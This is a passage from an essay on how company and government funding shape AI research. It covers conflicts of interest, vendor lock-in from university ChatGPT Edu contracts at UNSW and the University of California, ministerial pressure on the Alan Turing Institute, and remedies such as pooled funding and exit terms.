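Some academics also work for a company part-time. Yann LeCun, for example, kept his professorship at New York University while leading AI research at Facebook. Such arrangements give academics data and equipment that a university can't provide. They are uncommon in science as a whole. Bosten and Kleinberg cite an analysis of 22 million articles in which fewer than 5% of authors with several affiliations combined a university with a company.

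A company can object to what its researchers publish. Timnit Gebru, who co-wrote the *Gender Shades* audit, later joined Google and left in December 2020 after managers asked her to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models. She says Google fired her, while Google says it accepted her resignation. A professor in a similar dispute with a company would keep the university job but could lose the data and equipment that the research needs.

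### Does company money bias the findings?

None of these studies tested whether company ties change researchers' conclusions. Bosten and Kleinberg use a standard definition, under which people have a conflict of interest if they must exercise judgement on another's behalf and have an interest that tends to interfere with that judgement, even if they never act on that interest. For example, Gebru worked for Microsoft at the time of *Gender Shades*, yet the audit criticised Microsoft's product.

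Evidence from other fields is less reassuring. Reviews of medical research have found that studies funded by drug companies tend to favour the funder's product. In nutrition, the odds of a favourable rather than an unfavourable conclusion were about seven times as high when industry paid for the whole study. Reviewers could work this out because many trials address nearly the same question, such as whether a drug lowers blood pressure, whereas AI papers rarely share a question.

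Researchers could run a similar test on audits of chatbots. They could collect every published audit of political bias in the same few models, hide the funders' names, and ask readers to rate how favourable each conclusion is. If company-funded audits were more favourable to their funders, that would be a warning sign, but not proof, that funding influences conclusions, since companies may choose to fund people who already think well of their products.

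Money can also affect which questions researchers ask. Ahmed and Thompson cite work suggesting that AI researchers in companies concentrate on methods that need huge amounts of data and computing power, and pay less attention to ethics and to uses such as health care. Academics have a reason to choose similar projects if their universities have so few computers that they need a company's. Every resulting paper could be accurate while nobody studies whether a benefits office should use a chatbot at all. This seems a bigger danger to public values than false results, because other researchers can find an error more easily than a missing study.

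### How campus contracts create lock-in

UNSW Sydney, a large Australian university, shows how quickly a campus can adopt one company's product. It tried ChatGPT Edu, OpenAI's version for universities, with about 800 staff and a few classes over ten months. The university announced that 98% of participants wanted to keep it (Medianet, 2025). In one course, 115 students had more than 41,000 interactions in ten weeks, or about 36 per student per week. UNSW offered licences to 10,000 staff in late 2025 and announced in September 2026 that it would extend access to 80,000 students and staff, according to iTnews' *UNSW reveals new measures to deal with AI cheating*.

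The deal gives students who can't afford a subscription the same tool as those who can, with better privacy terms than a free account. UNSW (2025) states that prompts stay private and that nobody can use the data to train models. But a university that later wants to leave the deal will find it difficult.

Data builds up first, in the assistants that staff can create and share inside ChatGPT, which hold instructions, course files and past conversations. According to Information Age, OpenAI won't keep the university's data if the contract ends. That protects privacy, but a university that leaves also needs to take its work with it. A rival product could probably reuse a lecturer's instructions and files, but not features that exist only on OpenAI's platform.

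**Training** also ties people to a product. *OpenAI & UNSW Sydney launch ChatGPT Edu for 80,000* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that UNSW plans to build Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, into its courses. The university is also dividing assessments into those in which students can, can't or must use AI. If lecturers write a "must" assessment around one product, they will have to rewrite it when the product changes.

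**Integration** is the hardest kind of dependence to undo. Once a chatbot is connected to the library catalogue, the timetable and student records, engineers have to rebuild each connection if the university changes supplier. *Universities Need AI Infrastructure. They Don't Need AI Lock-In* (Smith, 2026) argues that the cost of leaving a platform rises the more work people do on it.

Suppose a university's staff have made 3,000 assistants, and each would take four hours to rebuild. At A$80 an hour, rebuilding them would cost A$960,000. Retraining 8,000 staff for two hours each would cost another A$1.28 million, and new connections to other systems would cost A$760,000. Switching would therefore cost A$3 million, or A$1 million a year over a three-year contract. A rival with an equally good product would have to charge at least A$1 million a year less for the university to recover that cost,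 so the existing supplier can raise its price by nearly that much without losing the customer.

A low starting price does not guarantee a good deal. The University of California is buying ChatGPT Edu for all its students and faculty for $1.2 million, according to LAist's *UC gives students free access to ChatGPT* (2026). With about 300,000 students, that is roughly $4 per student. The contract runs for one year from December 2026, according to a Korean-language report by 송 (2026), *캘리포니아대 교수진, 12월 발효 앞둔 오픈AI 챗GPT 계약에 “현명하지 않다” 반발*. Faculty representatives called the deal unwise, citing privacy, its effects on learning and a lack of consultation. The university replied that it had consulted them. A one-year term makes it easier to leave, but only if the university avoids building too much on the product in the meantime.

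Lock-in also weakens a university's position as a critic. The University of Oxford, for example, provides ChatGPT Edu to all staff and students as part of an "ongoing collaboration with OpenAI" (University of Oxford, 2025). An Oxford researcher who reported a serious fault in ChatGPT would be criticising the university's supplier and research partner. Nothing suggests that Oxford has discouraged such work, and academic freedom protects it, but a department hoping for OpenAI's support might prefer to study something else.

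Education ministers from 25 countries, including Britain and Brazil, signed a declaration on AI in education at a UNESCO meeting in Paris in September 2026, according to Panamá América's *Países de Unesco se comprometen a vigilar el uso de IA* (2026). A Chinese-language report by 穆 (2026), *联合国教科文组织在数字学习周发布《部长声明》*, puts the number of countries at 23. The declaration calls for systems that outsiders can audit and data that schools and universities can move. It also asks schools and universities to estimate the cost of leaving a system before they adopt it, and commits ministers to building the capacity to stop using one when necessary. The declaration isn't binding, so a university can still sign a contract that meets none of these terms.

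Many universities would find these conditions hard to meet. Most universities in Africa and Latin America already depend on Microsoft or Google for their digital systems, according to data presented by a UNESCO chair in Brasilia in 2025 and described in the National Open University of Nigeria's *Open Educational Resources Spotlighted as Digital Public Goods*.

### The minister and the Alan Turing Institute

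Public money removes the need for a corporate sponsor, but it gives the government similar influence. In July 2025 Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, wrote to the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI and data science. He told it to put defence and national security first and suggested new leadership to reflect that priority. Further government investment would depend on the institute delivering this vision, according to the BBC's *Minister tells Turing AI institute to focus on defence*. The institute had been working on health, the environment and security, and more recently on responsible AI and ethics.

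Staff at the Turing Institute complained to the charity regulator in August that it was at risk of collapse, and accused its leaders of mismanagement. The chair, Doug Gurr, replied that the institute would "step up at a time of national need", according to the BBC's *UK's Turing AI Institute responds to staff anger about defence focus*. The chief executive, Jean Innes, announced her resignation in September.

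The government's case has merit, because an elected minister can reasonably ask what taxpayers get from a £100 million grant, and the institute had problems before Kyle's letter. A 2024 review for its public funder recommended making future core funding depend on fixing its governance, according to Research Live (2024). At the end of that year, 93 staff signed a letter of no confidence in the leadership. UnHerd (2025) blamed the institute's troubles on its own lack of impact and its failure to prepare the government for major advances in AI. The article also attributed the closure of most research programmes to Kyle's letter, but the institute had already announced in April that it would continue only 22 of its 104 projects.

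In April 2026 UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public research funder, published a midterm review of the Alan Turing Institute. The panel found scientific excellence but judged value for money "not yet satisfactory", and it recommended a single mission with national resilience, security and defence at its core (UKRI, *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute*). Ministers had already been urging this (UKTN, 2026). UKRI depends on the same government, so its agreement is weaker evidence than an outsider's would be. By November a further review had found "positive progress" on value for money (Times Higher Education, *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’*, 2026).

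British law discourages ministers from choosing individual research projects but lets them set broad priorities, and Kyle's letter stayed within those limits. It still had a large effect because one funder could threaten the whole institute. Parallel Parliament's *Alan Turing Institute* (2025) records that in September 2025 the science minister, Lord Vallance, called the institute "an independent organisation" responsible for handling its own staff's complaints, but a legally independent institute can still be unable to refuse its main funder.

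Kyle changed the work of a second body more directly. When he renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, the government announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Ministers wanted it to concentrate on the most serious dangers. But the change removed equal treatment and free speech, two of the most widely shared public values, from the priorities of the British body with the best access to unreleased models.

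In April 2025 the US National Science Foundation began cancelling grants that no longer matched its priorities, including research on misinformation and diversity, and it ended more than a thousand. The Trump administration also froze over $2 billion in funding for Harvard, accusing the university of failing to protect Jewish students. Harvard replied that the government was trying to control its hiring and teaching. A federal judge ruled in September 2025 that the freeze was unlawful retaliation, and the administration appealed.

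Political pressure of this kind is at least visible, whereas a company can quietly decide not to renew a grant, which leaves nothing to challenge. Kyle's letter was public, so staff and journalists could criticise it, and Harvard could take its case to court.

### What the remedies cost and whether they work

Requiring authors to disclose their funding is the easiest remedy. It takes a few minutes per paper, yet in early 2025 the Association for Computational Linguistics, which runs the main language-processing conferences, did not require authors to declare conflicts of interest, although the same authors have to do so when they publish in journals. In medicine, disclosure let reviewers compare company-funded trials with others. It does less to protect individual readers. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, people estimated the value of a jar of coins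 with help from advisers who earned more when the estimates were too high. Advisers who had to disclose this gave higher figures than those who didn't, and the estimators didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it.

Pooled funding protects independence better, because companies pay but somebody else picks the projects. The best precedent is the Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution. The US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry have shared its costs since 1980, and neither chooses the research. In 2000 the institute published a reanalysis of two studies linking fine particles to early deaths. Industry had disputed the original findings, and the reanalysis largely confirmed them.

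An AI version wouldn't need much from each company. A levy of 0.1% on $100 billion of sales would raise $100 million a year, enough for more than 1,300 grants of the size Stanford gave its small AI projects in 2026. A voluntary fund is easier to start, but a company can leave after an unwelcome result. In 2019 Amazon and the National Science Foundation began jointly funding research on fairness in AI. The foundation alone selected the projects, but Amazon could still end its support.

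Researchers could also gain a legal right to study products without depending on a company's goodwill. The European Union's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers access to data from very large online platforms and search engines to study risks to society. Regulators pay to check the applicants, and companies pay to prepare the data. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. So the right can be enforced, but that case took about two years, long enough for an AI company to replace its model several times. The law also doesn't give researchers a general right to inspect language models.

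Protection from governments is much more expensive. The Turing Institute's £100 million grant covers five years, or £20 million a year. An endowment paying out 4% a year would need £500 million to provide the same income permanently. Germany's Volkswagen Foundation, which helped pay for Gnewuch and Ruas's study, is a working example. The federal and state governments set it up in 1961 with proceeds from privatising the carmaker, and it chooses its own projects. Part of its income still depends on Volkswagen dividends, so it isn't entirely independent of industry.

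An endowment also protects a badly run institute. With £500 million of its own, the Turing Institute could have ignored both the minister and the 93 staff who had lost confidence in its leaders. A longer version of the German technology assessment office's five-year contracts seems a better compromise, perhaps a grant of seven or ten years with a scientific review halfway through. The terms could forbid ministers from changing the research agenda during the grant. A later parliament could still break the agreement, but it would have to do so openly.

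Governments do find money for work they consider urgent. In October 2026 Britain announced an extra £120 million for its AI Security Institute, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That is more than the Turing Institute's five-year grant.

Exit terms are easiest to negotiate before a university signs a contract. The contract can require the supplier to export assistants, files and conversation records in a format that other products can read, keep the service running for six months after notice, and limit price rises on renewal. It should also let the university's researchers test the product and publish what they find. European universities may get some of these protections by law, since the EU's Data Act makes it easier to switch cloud services and bans switching fees from January 2027.

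Smith recommends that universities also control the software between users and models. A university would own the logins, privacy rules and connections to other systems, so it could change the model underneath them. UNSW is developing an environment with several models alongside its OpenAI contract. This approach costs more at first, because a university needs its own engineers and may pay two suppliers. A university could test it cheaply by moving one faculty to a different model for a term and recording what stopped working.
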